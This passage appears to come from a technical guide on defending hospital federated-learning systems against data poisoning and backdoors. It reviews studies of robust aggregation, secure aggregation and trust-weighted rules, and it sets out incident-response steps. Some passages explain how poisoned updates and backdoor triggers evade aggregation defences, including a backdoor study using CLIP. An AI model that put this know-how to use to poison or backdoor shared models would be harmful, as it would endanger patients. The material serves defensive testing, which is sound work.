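The clean baselines differ between the two rules, but the direction of the difference varies. The last column comes from the study's separate test of secure aggregation, which also began with an unencrypted, unpoisoned FedAvg model. Comparing it with the clean FedAvg baseline gives a rough idea of how much the error changes when the same training is repeated.

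| Centre | Patients | FedAvg | Median | Difference | FedAvg, separate run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 87.0 | 89.2 | +2.2 | 92.9 |
| B | 14 | 118.8 | 108.6 | −10.2 | 122.9 |
| C | 21 | 95.0 | 98.1 | +3.1 | 96.0 |
| D | 29 | 69.4 | 74.1 | +4.7 | 68.5 |
| E (outside) | 23 | 107.1 | 108.6 | +1.5 | 102.4 |

Averaged over the five centres, the error is almost the same under FedAvg (95.5 HU) and the median (95.7 HU). With the median, the error rose most at the largest training centre and fell at the smallest. This may be because the median ignores how many patients each centre has, but it could also be chance, since the two FedAvg runs differ by up to 5.9 HU, more than the median raised the error at any centre.

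The number of test patients is also small. The study reports an overall split of 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Applied at each training centre, that split would leave three to six test patients, and the 2024 version used two.

Repeated clean runs would answer the question. Raggio and colleagues ran five for each rule in 2024, and at Centre E the error under FedAvg with FedProx varied only between 98.3 and 101.6 HU. But they reported the best round of each run, chosen by its performance at Centre E, which makes the results look better and steadier than those of a model chosen in advance.

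Those runs also show why each rule should be tested on clean data as well as poisoned data. FedYogi, which adjusts the size of the server's step for each parameter, had an average error of 227 HU at Centre E with entirely clean data, even after tuning. That is slightly worse than FedAvg's error when Centre B's data was replaced by noise. A federation that tested FedYogi only with poisoned data could easily blame an attacker for errors caused by a poor choice of rule.

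### Damage under attack, and the worst-affected centre

The next table shows the damage caused by poisoning at 100% noise, calculated by subtracting each rule's own clean baseline. The averages are over the three other training centres and Centre E.

| Poisoned centre | FedAvg, average | FedAvg, worst | Median, average | Median, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 109 | 141 (at D) | 11 | 17 (at D) |
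| B | 133 | 179 (at D) | 5 | 8 (at D) |
| C | 568 | 723 (at B) | 12 | 25 (at D) |
| D | 669 | 680 (at E) | 15 | 29 (at C) |

Under FedAvg, poisoning Centre D does about five times as much damage on average as poisoning Centre B, though it has only about twice as many patients (37% of the training centres' total, compared with 18%). Capping a large hospital's weight might therefore reduce the damage by a larger proportion than it reduces the weight. However, the centres also differ in their images, and the study did not test a cap.

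The median removes most of the damage. With Centre D fully poisoned, it cuts errors from between 740 and 790 HU to 85 at Centre A, 123 at B, 127 at C and 131 at E. Compared with using the median on clean data, Centre A's error is no higher, while Centre C's is 28.5 HU higher. The median adds 3.1 HU of error even on clean data, so Centre C's error is 31.6 HU higher than with FedAvg on clean data.

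Part of the attack's remaining effect comes from having only four nodes. The median of four values is the average of the middle two. If the honest centres send 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 and the poisoned one sends something far lower, the median is 0.09. If it sends something far higher, the median is 0.11. The poisoned centre can't push the median any further, but it can keep pulling it towards one side of the honest range.

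Another part of the 22 HU of damage at Centre E may come from losing Centre D's good data, which no aggregation rule can restore. The data for Centres D and E came from the same public collection, and Raggio and colleagues described the two centres' images in 2024 as covering similar regions of the head. Without Centre D, the model would have few training images like those at Centre E. A run that left Centre D out would show how much of the damage came from this loss, but the study does not report one.

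Suppose, for illustration, that the federation had set a failure limit of 20 HU of damage, well above the 6 HU that separates the two clean runs. The median would pass all 12 poisonings when judged by the average, but when judged by the worst-affected centre it would fail the two in which Centre C or Centre D sent pure noise. FedAvg would fail seven by the worst-centre standard: all four at 100% and three of the four at 50%.

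A robust rule can also make a failure harder to notice. When Centre D is totally corrupted, FedAvg produces images too damaged for any radiotherapy department to use. The median produces images that look like a head, with some artefacts, but their values are less accurate. Raggio and colleagues found that the rise in error at Centre E was statistically significant in most cases with 50% or 100% noise.

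### Why mild noise looks like an ordinary hospital

At 10% noise, the choice of aggregation rule seems to matter less. FedAvg had the lower error in five of the 16 comparisons, so Raggio and colleagues suspect that noise this mild could be mistaken for natural variation.

In all five comparisons where FedAvg did better, the poisoned centre was A or B, which have the fewest patients, and the poison did little damage under either rule. In four of the five, FedAvg's lead was at most a fraction of a HU larger than with clean data. When Centre C or D was poisoned, the median did better every time. FedAvg's errors rose by 4 to 16 HU, while the median's rose by less than 5 HU and sometimes fell. The median therefore appears to have protected against mild noise from a large centre, though each result comes from a single run.

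Noticing the attack is harder than limiting it. With 10% noise at Centre D, the error at Centre E under FedAvg rose from 107 to 121 HU. Someone who had seen the clean result might wonder why, but anyone else would probably blame the scanner, since Centre B's error was 119 HU even without an attack. If a hospital is already compromised when the federation starts, nobody has a clean result for comparison.

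The honest centres' scans differ. Centre A's images stop at the mouth. Some of Centre C's lack the top of the skull, and others contain metal artefacts. Centre B used a combined PET and MRI scanner, and its CT slices were so thick that the skull looks larger than it is. Raggio and colleagues kept Centre B in the 2024 federation partly to introduce this kind of variation. In one of Centre B's test cases, the model produced a smaller, more realistic skull than the one in the reference scan, so some of the centre's high error reflects flaws in the reference.

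The poison can resemble these differences quite closely, because blending does more than add speckle. It also pulls every value towards the volume's average. Suppose that average is −500 HU, because much of the volume is air. With 10% noise, dense bone at 1,000 HU becomes, on average,

$$0.9 \times 1{,}000 + 0.1 \times (-500) = 850$$

and soft tissue at 40 HU becomes −14. Over thousands of slices, the speckle tends to cancel out during training, but the shift does not. An honest scanner can produce a similar shift. Centre A took its CT scans at 140 kilovolts and the others at 120, and bone generally appears less dense at a higher voltage.

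The study, however, measured only the finished images and did not run any detector on the updates, so the claim that 10% noise would escape detection remains a reasonable guess. Raggio and colleagues suggest comparing the directions of the updates in future work.

### From Hounsfield units to radiation dose

Radiotherapy software uses CT values to work out how much radiation each tissue absorbs. If a synthetic CT is wrong, the calculated dose is wrong too, and staff may adjust the beams to correct a problem that doesn't exist.

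Chourak, Barateau and colleagues (2023), in *Determination of acceptable Hounsfield units uncertainties via a sensitivity analysis*, added artificial errors to the CT scans of 39 men with prostate cancer and recalculated the dose at the centre of the prostate. The calculated dose fell when the CT values were too high and rose when they were too low. An error of 200 HU in a region 30 millimetres wide lowered the dose by 0.5 gray on average, out of a prescribed 78. In the blended example above, bone and soft tissue both come out too low, so the software would overestimate the dose reaching the tumour, and a planner who trusted it might give the patient too little.

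The direction of an error matters as much as its size. A synthetic CT has an average absolute error of 30 HU whether every point is 30 HU too high or half the points are 30 HU too high and half are 30 HU too low. But much of the error cancels out along a beam's path in the mixed case, while it builds up in the uniform case. The 2026 review *Conditional Diffusion Models for CT Image Synthesis from CBCT* estimates that a systematic shift of 30 to 50 HU in soft tissue changes the dose by roughly 1% to 3%. It adds that errors extending over several centimetres can do more local harm than random noise of the same size.

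The 28.5 HU increase in error at Centre C is close to that range, but it can't be converted into a dose. It measures absolute error over the whole volume, and the study doesn't report the direction of the errors or any dose calculations.

*Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition using data from 2,362 patients, in which image quality was only moderately related to dose accuracy. The best method for turning MRI into CT had an average error of about 65 HU. For the leading methods, X-ray doses matched those from real CT scans within 2% and 2 millimetres at more than 98% of points, compared with only about 85% for proton beams. The remaining image errors were concentrated where tissue meets air or bone, and they affected the dose further along the beam.

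A radiotherapy federation should therefore set its failure limit in dose as well as in Hounsfield units (HU), with a separate limit for protons if any member uses them. It should also record the average signed error for bone and soft tissue. Chourak and colleagues argue that no single HU limit suits every treatment and recommend that each centre work out its own. In their experiments, errors in the soft tissue around the organs changed the dose at the prostate more than errors in the prostate itself, so a limit that covers only the target would miss much of the risk.

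### Running secure aggregation and the median together

Raggio and colleagues tested privacy separately, with no poisoned centre. Their attacker controlled the server, already had a patient's MRI and CT scans, and wanted to know whether a particular centre had trained on them. The attacker calculated the gradient those scans would produce and checked whether it pointed in the same direction as the centre's update.

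Without protection, the attack's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99 at the four training centres. With secure aggregation, it fell to 0.23 at Centre A, 0.46 at B, 0.56 at C and 0.54 at D. Image quality hardly changed. The error fell by 5.9 HU at Centre A and by less than 2 HU at B, C and E, and rose by 0.4 HU at D. Encryption should not improve a model, so these differences are probably due to chance.

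Raggio and colleagues describe the protected results as near random. That is fair for three of the centres, but Centre A's 0.23 is far from the 0.5 expected from random guessing. An attacker who knew that the scores at Centre A were inverted could reverse them and reach 0.77. The low value may be due to a small sample, and a repeat run would help to check this. The test also covered only whether an attacker could tell which centre had used a patient's scans. An attacker might still learn from the average of all the updates that some centre had used them.

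The study calls secure aggregation and the median complementary defences, but it did not run them together. It used Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. Flower's *Secure Aggregation Protocols* confirms that the framework's secure aggregation hides the individual updates that the median needs, so switching on both would probably leave only the privacy protection working.

In Flower's *Source code for flwr.server.workflow.secure_aggregation.secaggplus_workflow*, the server removes the masks from the total, calculates the weighted average and copies it into every node's result before calling the aggregation rule. The rule in Flower's *Source code for flwr.server.strategy.fedmedian* would then take the median of identical results. For the five hospitals in the running example, it would receive five copies of −0.218 and return −0.218, the same result as FedAvg.

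That part of the code does not check whether the rule needs individual updates. The log would show that secure aggregation had completed, so an administrator could believe that both defences were active. Testing each defence separately, as the study did, would not reveal the problem, so a federation would need to poison a hospital with both switched on. With pure noise at Centre D, the error at Centre E should then return to about 787 HU instead of staying near 131, which would expose the problem immediately. A federation should therefore repeat at least its most damaging test on the exact configuration it plans to use.

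Other robust rules can work with secure aggregation. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, compute an approximate geometric median from a fixed number of secure averages, so the server does not need to see any individual update. Encrypted versions of Krum and the trimmed mean can also be used, but they require more computing resources.

### What random noise leaves untested

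The MRI study is a good model for a test, but it covers only part of a realistic threat. It had four training centres and poisoned only one at a time. It did not test two hospitals with the same faulty software, which would make up half of this federation and could defeat the median. A larger federation might also behave differently, as Raggio and colleagues acknowledge.

Noise is also a poor simulation of an attack with a specific goal. An insider who wanted to cause underdosing could lower every bone value by 100 HU and change nothing else in the scan. An intruder who controlled the training software could send updates just inside the range of those from uncompromised hospitals. A federation could add both attacks to its test. The shifted scans would be easy to make and would also simulate an accidental calibration fault.

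The study did not include a backdoor either, but *Secure yet fragile*, published in April 2026, did. It used five simulated nodes and CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text. The nodes kept CLIP's image network fixed and trained only the final classifier, for 50 rounds. The success rates of 99.93% and 100% under FedAvg, mentioned earlier, came from images of colorectal tissue and kidney cells.

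These look like almost perfect backdoors until one checks the accuracy on ordinary images.

| Images | FedAvg accuracy, no attack | FedAvg accuracy, backdoor attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs | 90.1% | 33.2% | 70.8% |
| Colorectal tissue | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.93% |
| Kidney cells | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |

A backdoored model should behave normally unless an image contains the trigger, but these models had largely stopped working. A model that gave the attacker's answer for every image would also have a success rate of 100%, and its accuracy would be the share of images for which that answer was correct. The FedAvg results are also identical at all three attack strengths, and on kidney cells a second training method has the same accuracy (32.07%) and success rate (100%) as FedAvg. The models had probably collapsed, which is serious, but a hospital would notice it on the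 first day of testing.

The FedProx results from the same experiments are more worrying because the poisoned models could pass an ordinary accuracy check. On colorectal tissue, accuracy was about 76% with the attack and 75% without it, yet the trigger worked on 51% to 56% of images. On kidney cells, accuracy fell only from 46% to about 44%, and the trigger worked almost every time. *Secure yet fragile* doesn't state how many of the five nodes were malicious, what the trigger looked like or how many images carried it, so a hospital group can't tell how much access an attacker would need.

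Most of that paper concerns a different kind of attack, which makes tiny changes to images after training has finished. Strong attacks of this kind reduced FedAvg's accuracy on colorectal tissue to between 12% and 20%. The attacker must alter each image before the model processes it, but doesn't need to poison a hospital's training data. Those figures are therefore weak evidence of how well an aggregation rule resists a compromised node, and this kind of attack should be tested separately.

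To test for backdoors, a federation can add a small mark to some of one hospital's training images and change their labels to a chosen answer. After training, it should measure accuracy on ordinary images and how often the model gives the chosen answer with the mark (the attack success rate) and without it. If the model gives that answer on 100% of marked images and 95% of unmarked ones, the mark has added only 5 percentage points and the model is broken. If the figures are 60% and 2%, the backdoor works, though overall accuracy may look normal.

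## Judging published claims of accuracy and resilience in health care

Poisoning a federation on purpose can take weeks, so a hospital group choosing a defence will usually start from published results. Many recent papers combine federated learning with encryption, anomaly detection or trust scores, and report near-normal accuracy even when a large share of the nodes is malicious. Seven questions help to judge how much of this would carry over to real hospitals:

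1. Did the data come from separate hospitals, or did the researchers cut one dataset into pieces? Pieces of one dataset tend to share the same equipment and labelling habits, which makes bad updates easier to spot.
2. How many nodes took part, and how many were bad? "10% malicious" may mean one node out of ten, and some rules need a minimum number of nodes to withstand even one bad one.
3. Did the attackers know the defence? A single attacker who did was enough to defeat Krum or norm clipping.
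4. How accurate is the model when nobody attacks, and how does that compare with a well-tuned FedAvg?
5. How did the worst-affected hospital fare?
6. How uncertain are the figures? If a model gets a share $A$ of $m$ test cases right, the 95% margin of error is roughly $\pm 2\sqrt{A(1-A)/m}$, before counting any variation between training runs.
7. Did encryption and screening run at the same time, on the same updates?

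Even careful studies rarely do well on all seven. Raggio and colleagues used scans from separate centres and reported the error at each one, but they tested encryption and the median separately.

### Five proposals and their main results

*Dynamic Trust-Aware Federated Aggregation for Privacy-Aware Multicentric Healthcare AI*, which Badidi and Elharrouss presented at a workshop in July 2026, describes DTAFA, a trust-weighted aggregation rule. The server scores each site on three signals: how closely the direction of its update matches that of the median update, how steady the size of its updates is, and how closely its reported mix of labels matches the overall mix. To weight the site's update, the server multiplies the site's number of records by its trust score and by the result of a separate check on the current update.

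Alhamrani, Bamashmoos and Khairallah (2026), in *Trustworthy Federated Learning with Blockchain-Based Consensus for Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, use a blockchain, a shared log that no single member can rewrite unnoticed. Their method adapts proof of stake, in which members with a larger stake have more influence. A hospital's stake here is its average accuracy in past rounds, and the server excludes any hospital whose stake is 0.5 or lower.

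FedSecure-Chain, described in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026), also uses a blockchain, but only to keep records. It filters out unusual updates, combines the rest with a robust rule such as Krum or the median, and records a digital fingerprint of each update.

*Risk-Aware Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2025) describes MedGuard-FL, a system for monitoring patients at home. The system screens incoming device data and adjusts both the privacy noise and the screening threshold according to how ill the patient is. *OptiGradTrust* (Karami, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2025) calculates six features of each update and trains a neural network to turn them into trust weights.

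One way to compare such results is to ask how much of the accuracy lost to an attack the defence restores:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{defended}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}$$

A value of 100% means the defence undid all the damage. A value well above 100% means the model did better with the attack than without it, which suggests the runs differed in some other way.

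| System | Test data | Bad nodes | Accuracy, no attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Share recovered | Screened encrypted updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTAFA | Everyday photographs | 20 of 100 | 38.9% | 7.3% | 36.0% | 91% | No |
| Proof-of-stake blockchain | Retinal scans | 5 of 10 | 74.6% | 46.3% | 88.7% | 150% | Apparently not |
| FedSecure-Chain | Breast tumour records | 2 of 10 | 94.2% | 75% to 84% | 91.3% to 93.1% | 85% to 89% | No |
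| MedGuard-FL | Intensive-care records | None of 3, but 10 of 102 device packets | 86.7% | Not reported | About 83% | – | Not shown |
| OptiGradTrust | Synthetic brain MRI | 3 of 10 | 97.2% | Not reported | 96.6% | – | No |

### Stand-ins for hospital data

All five studies simulated their hospitals. Badidi and Elharrouss used everyday photographs and lines of Shakespeare as stand-ins for medical images and patient histories, and they say so. They shrank the photographs to 8 by 8 pixels and trained a very simple model, which explains why its accuracy was only 38.9% with no attack. An experiment like this can show that an aggregation rule works as intended, but not how the rule would treat a hospital with unusual patients.

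A test that uses medical data can still be unrealistic. Alhamrani and colleagues divided 28-by-28-pixel images evenly among ten nodes, so no simulated hospital had unusual data. The "Alzheimer's MRI" images in OptiGradTrust came from a neural network that generates artificial scans, so the differences between real scanners are largely missing. Alruwaili and Moulahi had 397 training records for ten nodes, or about 40 each. They call the dataset a proof of concept, yet conclude that secure collaborative AI is "practical and ready for clinical deployment".

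MedGuard-FL used real intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a public database from a single hospital in Boston, divided into three balanced parts. The labels are a bigger problem than the split. The researchers labelled each patient as stable, critical or an emergency using an adapted version of NEWS2, a standard score that nurses calculate from vital signs. Because the model's inputs also included vital signs, it was largely learning to reproduce a known formula, which is much easier than predicting what will happen to a patient. This also makes flipped labels unusually easy to catch, because the system can compare a label with the vital signs that produced it, and few diagnoses can be checked this way.

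None of the five papers reports the shared model's accuracy at each hospital during an attack, though those figures would provide little information with evenly divided data.

### A large gain over a broken baseline

DTAFA's headline result is an accuracy up to 28.7 percentage points higher than FedAvg's. That gap comes from a test on photographs in which 20% of the sites reversed their updates and multiplied them by five. DTAFA scored 36.0% and FedAvg scored 7.3%. Guessing among the ten categories would score about 10%, so FedAvg had already failed, and almost any working defence would have beaten it by a wide margin.

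The median is a fairer comparison.

| Share of bad sites | Photographs: median | Photographs: DTAFA | Shakespeare: median | Shakespeare: DTAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 38.9% | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| 10% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 24.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 35.1% | 36.0% | 23.7% | 23.4% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 33.4% | 21.6% | 20.7% |

DTAFA beats the median by at most 3.4 points on photographs, and the median does slightly better on Shakespeare at the two highest attack rates. DTAFA's more useful advantage may be its accuracy when there is no attack. On the Shakespeare task without an attack, the median scores 3.1 points below FedAvg's 27.4%, while DTAFA scores only 0.2 points below. Both take about the same server time, 1.55 times FedAvg's for DTAFA and 1.60 times for the median.

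Trust scores may not be the main reason DTAFA works. With 30% of the sites attacking the photograph model, honest sites ended with an average trust score of 0.64 and attackers with 0.54, a difference that alone would reduce an attacker's weight by only about 16%. The check on the current update has a larger effect, because it cuts the weight of a fully reversed update to a tenth. Clipping also matters, since removing it lowered accuracy in the 20% test from 36.0% to 29.9%. Badidi and Elharrouss don't report results for FedAvg with clipping alone, which would be the simplest alternative for a hospital group.

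It is similarly unclear whether OptiGradTrust's lead over other defences comes from detecting attackers. When the simulated hospitals had different mixes of cases, it averaged 95.0% across five attacks on the synthetic MRI images, compared with 93.4% for the best rival. But it also uses a modified training method that keeps some scanner-specific parameters at each hospital. With no attack and the same mix of cases, that method alone reached 95.2%, compared with 84.2% for FedAvg. Karami and colleagues state that all the defences used identical settings, but not whether those included the training method. If they didn't, the training method may account for the whole 1.6-point lead.

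One of the rival methods also seems to be the wrong one. The FLAME that Karami and colleagues cite is a system for people who own several devices, and it shares only its name with the backdoor defence described earlier.

### Accuracy that rises under attack

The blockchain results are the most impressive in the table and the hardest to believe. On retinal scans, the model was 74.6% accurate when all ten hospitals were honest, 87.9% accurate when one had flipped its labels, and 88.7% accurate when five had. The test set had 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain a 14-point improvement.

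With five compromised hospitals, accuracy was also much higher with encryption alone (81.9%) than without it (46.3%). Encryption should have made little difference, because Alhamrani and colleagues describe adding up the encrypted updates with FedAvg and decrypting the result, which should give almost the same model as adding them up unencrypted. Some other setting must have changed between the runs, and the same change could account for much of the improvement credited to the blockchain. A run with proof of stake and no attackers would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

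Other figures in the paper don't match either. A separate comparison gives FedAvg 72.1% with half the nodes poisoned, but the main results give it 46.3% on retinal scans and 35.2% on kidney cells. The separate comparison also gives Krum 81.3%, but Krum's guarantee requires at least 13 nodes when five are poisoned, and the test used only ten.

These experiments don't examine a weakness in the stake. The paper says that each hospital keeps a list of its own past accuracy, so a compromised hospital could falsely report good scores. Even honestly calculated scores could mislead, because a model trained on flipped labels will score well on test cases with the same flipped labels. Honest hospitals averaged only 54.7% accuracy in the first round on kidney cells, so one with harder cases could easily fall below the 50% cut-off and lose its place.

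### Small test sets and adjusted figures

FedSecure-Chain's results look more plausible, with 94.2% accuracy before an attack and 91.3% to 93.1% with a defence. But the test set had only 86 patients, so each patient accounts for 1.2 percentage points and the margin of error is about 5 points. The clean model classified about one more patient correctly than the best defended one. Alruwaili and Moulahi ran each experiment five times with different random seeds, which shows how much training varies but doesn't make up for having so few patients.

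A more serious concern is that some of the figures may not be measurements. The paper states that the attack success rates "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values", and says of the detector's precision and recall that "we adopt expected detection scores". Even on a charitable reading, neither phrase describes results a hospital could rely on. Until the researchers publish the unadjusted results, a federation shouldn't use these numbers to choose a defence.

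The paper also tests a different defence against each attack: one filter with Krum against flipped labels, another filter with Krum against altered updates, and the first filter with the median against backdoors. A real federation has to choose a defence before it knows what the attacker will do, so it would need results for every combination against every attack.

MedGuard-FL reports accuracies that are hard to reconcile. The unprotected shared model scored 86.7%. With fixed privacy noise and robust aggregation, accuracy rose to 93.0%, which the paper describes as "effectively matching the non-secure baseline", but noise and filtering shouldn't add 6 points. With the adaptive defence under attack, accuracy was about 83%. The paper describes this as no loss of clinical performance, but a drop of almost 4 points from the unprotected model could matter in a system meant to recognise emergencies.

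The paper's claim of less than 2.5% extra time also needs care, because it compares the adaptive defence with a version that already has fixed protection. The secured system appears to take about half as long as an unprotected one because, according to the paper, only the unprotected timing includes data preparation.

### Attacks that suit the defence

None of the five papers reports a test against an attacker who has studied the defence and tried to get around it. Alhamrani and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work. Alruwaili and Moulahi assume that attackers don't know the defence's settings. They label two attacks "adaptive", but they mean that the attacks change between rounds, so it helps to check what the word means in each paper.

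DTAFA was tested only against reversed updates. Its strongest signal is the direction of an update, and a reversed update points as far from the honest ones as possible. A backdoor update that points in roughly the same direction as the honest ones would keep most of its weight. Karami and colleagues tested five attacks, including random noise and updates multiplied by ten, but did not test a backdoor.

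In the MedGuard-FL study, the researchers fitted the defence to the attacks. They added checks until no attack succeeded, including a check designed specifically for flipped labels, and set the detector's limits to suit the share of bad packets they had planted, which was 10%. The detector rejected all ten bad packets in each of the three attacks. With only ten bad packets per attack, however, a detector that missed a quarter of bad packets on average would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The paper does acknowledge that a different share of bad packets would need different limits.

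All three hospitals in MedGuard-FL behaved honestly, so the study doesn't test whether the shared model would withstand a compromised hospital. Its fixed-privacy version used Multi-Krum, but three hospitals are too few for that rule's guarantee to hold.

### Encryption and screening on the same updates

Papers often list encryption and screening as parts of one system without showing that they work together. Badidi and Elharrouss write that secure aggregation could protect the updates in DTAFA, and leave this to future work. But DTAFA's trust score, like most of OptiGradTrust's six features, depends on individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation would hide.

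FedSecure-Chain stores a hash of each update on a blockchain and doesn't encrypt the updates for aggregation. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the update, so it can reveal later tampering. But an update that was already poisoned when it was hashed also has a valid hash, so the blockchain would record it like any other update.

In the blockchain study, Alhamrani and colleagues say that their system combines encryption with proof of stake, but their measurements suggest that it doesn't. On retinal scans, a round took 513 seconds with plain federated training, 3,511 seconds with encryption and 124 seconds with proof of stake. A system that included the encryption could hardly be 28 times faster than the encryption alone. The reported traffic of 440 megabytes per round also suggests that the updates were unencrypted. The model has about 11 million parameters, which take up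 44 megabytes at four bytes each, so ten unencrypted updates would come to 440 megabytes, while encrypted updates would be many times larger.

MedGuard-FL describes a cloud layer that both applies a robust rule and hides each hospital's contribution. The rule compares each hospital's predictions on a shared set of cases, but the paper doesn't explain how the server could do this while keeping every contribution hidden. The tests of Lancelot, by contrast, ran both steps together.

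### Tracing a 98% misdiagnosis rate

To support the case for OptiGradTrust, Karami and colleagues cite an earlier study, BatFL. They write that it showed how a single malicious hospital could embed subtle artefacts that forced "98% misdiagnosis rates" while evading conventional defences.

The reference is hard to trace because its details are wrong. It attributes an article in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* to M. Xi, L. Sun and P. Chen. According to the publication record, Xi, Li and colleagues (2021) presented the work, *BatFL*, at a conference on quality of service, and neither Sun nor Chen is among the six authors.

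The example leaves out that BatFL is a method for detecting backdoors in e-health federations. Two of its authors later returned to the subject in a book, *Backdoor Attacks against Learning-Based Algorithms* (2024), in which Li, Zhu and colleagues devote a chapter to backdoor attacks on e-health federations and to a detector based on the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each participant contributes to a joint result. They evaluate the detector on text and image classification.

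The 98% seems most likely to be an attack success rate, which applies only to inputs with the trigger. If one scan in 1,000 carries the trigger, the backdoor would cause about one wrong diagnosis per 1,000 scans, whereas a 98% misdiagnosis rate would mean 980. A targeted attack on one patient would still be serious, but it is a different danger from a model that misdiagnoses almost every patient.

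The 98% figure remains unconfirmed. Karami and colleagues don't say how many hospitals took part, what kind of scans they used or how many of the scans carried the trigger. A hospital group shouldn't use the figure in a risk assessment unless someone has matched it to a result in the 2021 paper.

Summary tables can distort earlier results too. Alhamrani and colleagues describe an earlier blockchain system in which 10% of the nodes were malicious. In their text, they explain that the poisoned nodes' own accuracy fell to 30%, while the shared model's dropped by 7%. Their comparison table instead lists a 30% reduction in accuracy for that system, alongside their own 88.66%.

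### What federations of real hospitals report

Federations that have trained across real hospitals provide much better evidence of accuracy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 20 institutions trained EXAM, a model that used chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen a patient would need. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports an average AUC above 0.92 for predictions 24 and 72 hours ahead. Averaged across the sites, EXAM's AUC was 16% higher than that of models each site trained alone, and its performance on other sites' patients was 38% better.

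*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that the FeTS federation trained to outline glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain tumour. The training used scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Compared with a model trained on a much smaller public dataset, outlines improved by 33% for the part of the tumour that surgeons would target and by 23% for its full extent. These gains show the value of more data, but not how FeTS would compare with a model trained on the same scans in one place.

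Both results are averages and depend on the sites sending honest updates. EXAM's extra protection was for privacy. Dayan and colleagues found that the model did about as well when sites shared only 25% of their weight updates, which gives an eavesdropper less information. A compromised hospital could still poison the part it shares, and the published EXAM results don't include a test with a compromised site.

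Badidi and Elharrouss observe that neither FeTS, nor an earlier brain-tumour study, nor a federation that predicted deaths from COVID-19 addresses how to change a site's influence when its updates become unreliable or hostile. The MedGuard-FL paper also notes that the earlier brain-tumour study assumed trustworthy participants and had no protection against poisoning.

The newer federations described earlier are similar. The German histopathology network used plain FedAvg, and the protections in the Swedish study of cardiovascular risk were meant to guard against outsiders and preserve privacy, not to stop a compromised member.

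The accuracy gains and the resilience figures come from different experiments, so a federation can't assume it will get both. EXAM's 16% improvement came from a federation without a compromised site. Using a median or Krum rule might reduce that gain, especially at hospitals with unusual patients. A working federation would have to measure the gain at every site during its own poisoning test to find out.

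## Isolating a compromised node and recovering the model

Poisoning a hospital on purpose shows a federation how much damage to expect. It also needs a plan for the day a real hospital comes under suspicion, whether a detector has flagged its updates or its own staff have found an intruder. The response has seven steps:

1. Suspend the node. The server revokes its certificate, refuses its updates and stops sending it new models, which an intruder could use to adjust the attack.
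2. Stop releases. No hospital installs a newer model, and any site using a doubtful one switches to a fallback.
3. Keep the evidence. The hospital copies the training machine's disk, logs and records before anyone reinstalls it.
4. Find the last sound model, the last one trained before the compromise could have begun.
5. Retrain without the node.
6. Retest the new model at every hospital.
7. Decide whether to readmit the node.

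Suspension can be quick because it is easy to reverse. Suspending an honest hospital for a week does little harm, but expelling it permanently could leave its patients with a model that doesn't suit them.

Revoking one certificate is sometimes not enough. If all the hospitals share a decryption key, as in the SHEFL experiments, the intruder still has a working copy and every hospital needs a new key. If the fault may lie in shared software, the federation has to suspend every site that uses it. In the earlier threat model for eight hospitals, that would leave three hospitals, and training should stop.

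### What to store beforehand

| Record | Use after an attack |
|---|---|
| Every round's model, with its date and hash | Rolling back to a version that nobody has altered |
| Each node's update, signed with its key | Tracing bad updates; most unlearning methods |
| Who took part in each round, with what weight, software and data version | Dating the compromise; finding other sites with the same fault |
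| Each model's test results at each hospital | Seeing when performance changed |
| The model version behind each clinical result | Finding patients whose care needs review |

Storage is cheap for a group of hospitals. A model with 21.3 million parameters, like the skin model in the Lancelot tests, takes up 85 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Over 100 rounds, eight hospitals would produce about 68 gigabytes of updates, and the server would produce 8.5 gigabytes of models.

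TLS authenticates an update only in transit, so each hospital should also sign the update itself. The signature later proves that someone used the hospital's key, but not who. Because stored updates can reveal information about patients, the server should encrypt them and delete them after a fixed period. That period must be longer than an attack might go unnoticed, which could be more than a year.

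Secure aggregation prevents the server from storing readable individual updates. For round 41, the server has a record of the eight participating hospitals and the sum of their updates, but it cannot identify which hospital sent the poisoned one. It could retrain the model eight times, leaving out a different hospital each time, to find which run removes the fault.

A federation could instead keep the masked messages and agree in advance on when the hospitals may jointly open one. In the earlier three-hospital example, the compromised hospital C sent 738. If A and B disclose the masks they shared with C, investigators can calculate

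$$738 + 862 + 250 = 1{,}850$$

which becomes 850 and stands for −150, an update of −1.50. They would also need C's private mask, which the protocol's rules normally withhold once the shared masks are known. Any exception weakens privacy. With only three hospitals, A and B could then work out each other's updates too.

### A compromise at round 40, discovered at round 100

Suppose an intruder takes over one of eight hospitals just after round 40 and the federation finds out after round 100. The 60 models from rounds 41 to 100 are all in doubt. The simulated MRI-to-CT federation of Raggio and colleagues took about 25 minutes per round, and at that speed the choices look like this:

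| Option | New training | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the round-40 model as it is | None | None | Loses 60 rounds of learning |
| Resume from round 40 without the node | 60 rounds | 25 hours | Fails if the compromise began earlier |
| Retrain from the start without the node | 100 rounds | 42 hours | Slowest |
| Unlearn from round 100 | About 50 rounds, with one method described below | 21 hours | A backdoor may survive |

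Retraining from the start takes only 17 hours longer than resuming from round 40, which is little compared with the time investigation and testing will take. A hospital group should usually accept the delay, because it is hard to tell when a compromise began. Logs may show when an intruder first connected to the training machine, but not when someone first changed a label. If an insider mislabelled records before round 1, no stored model is sound.

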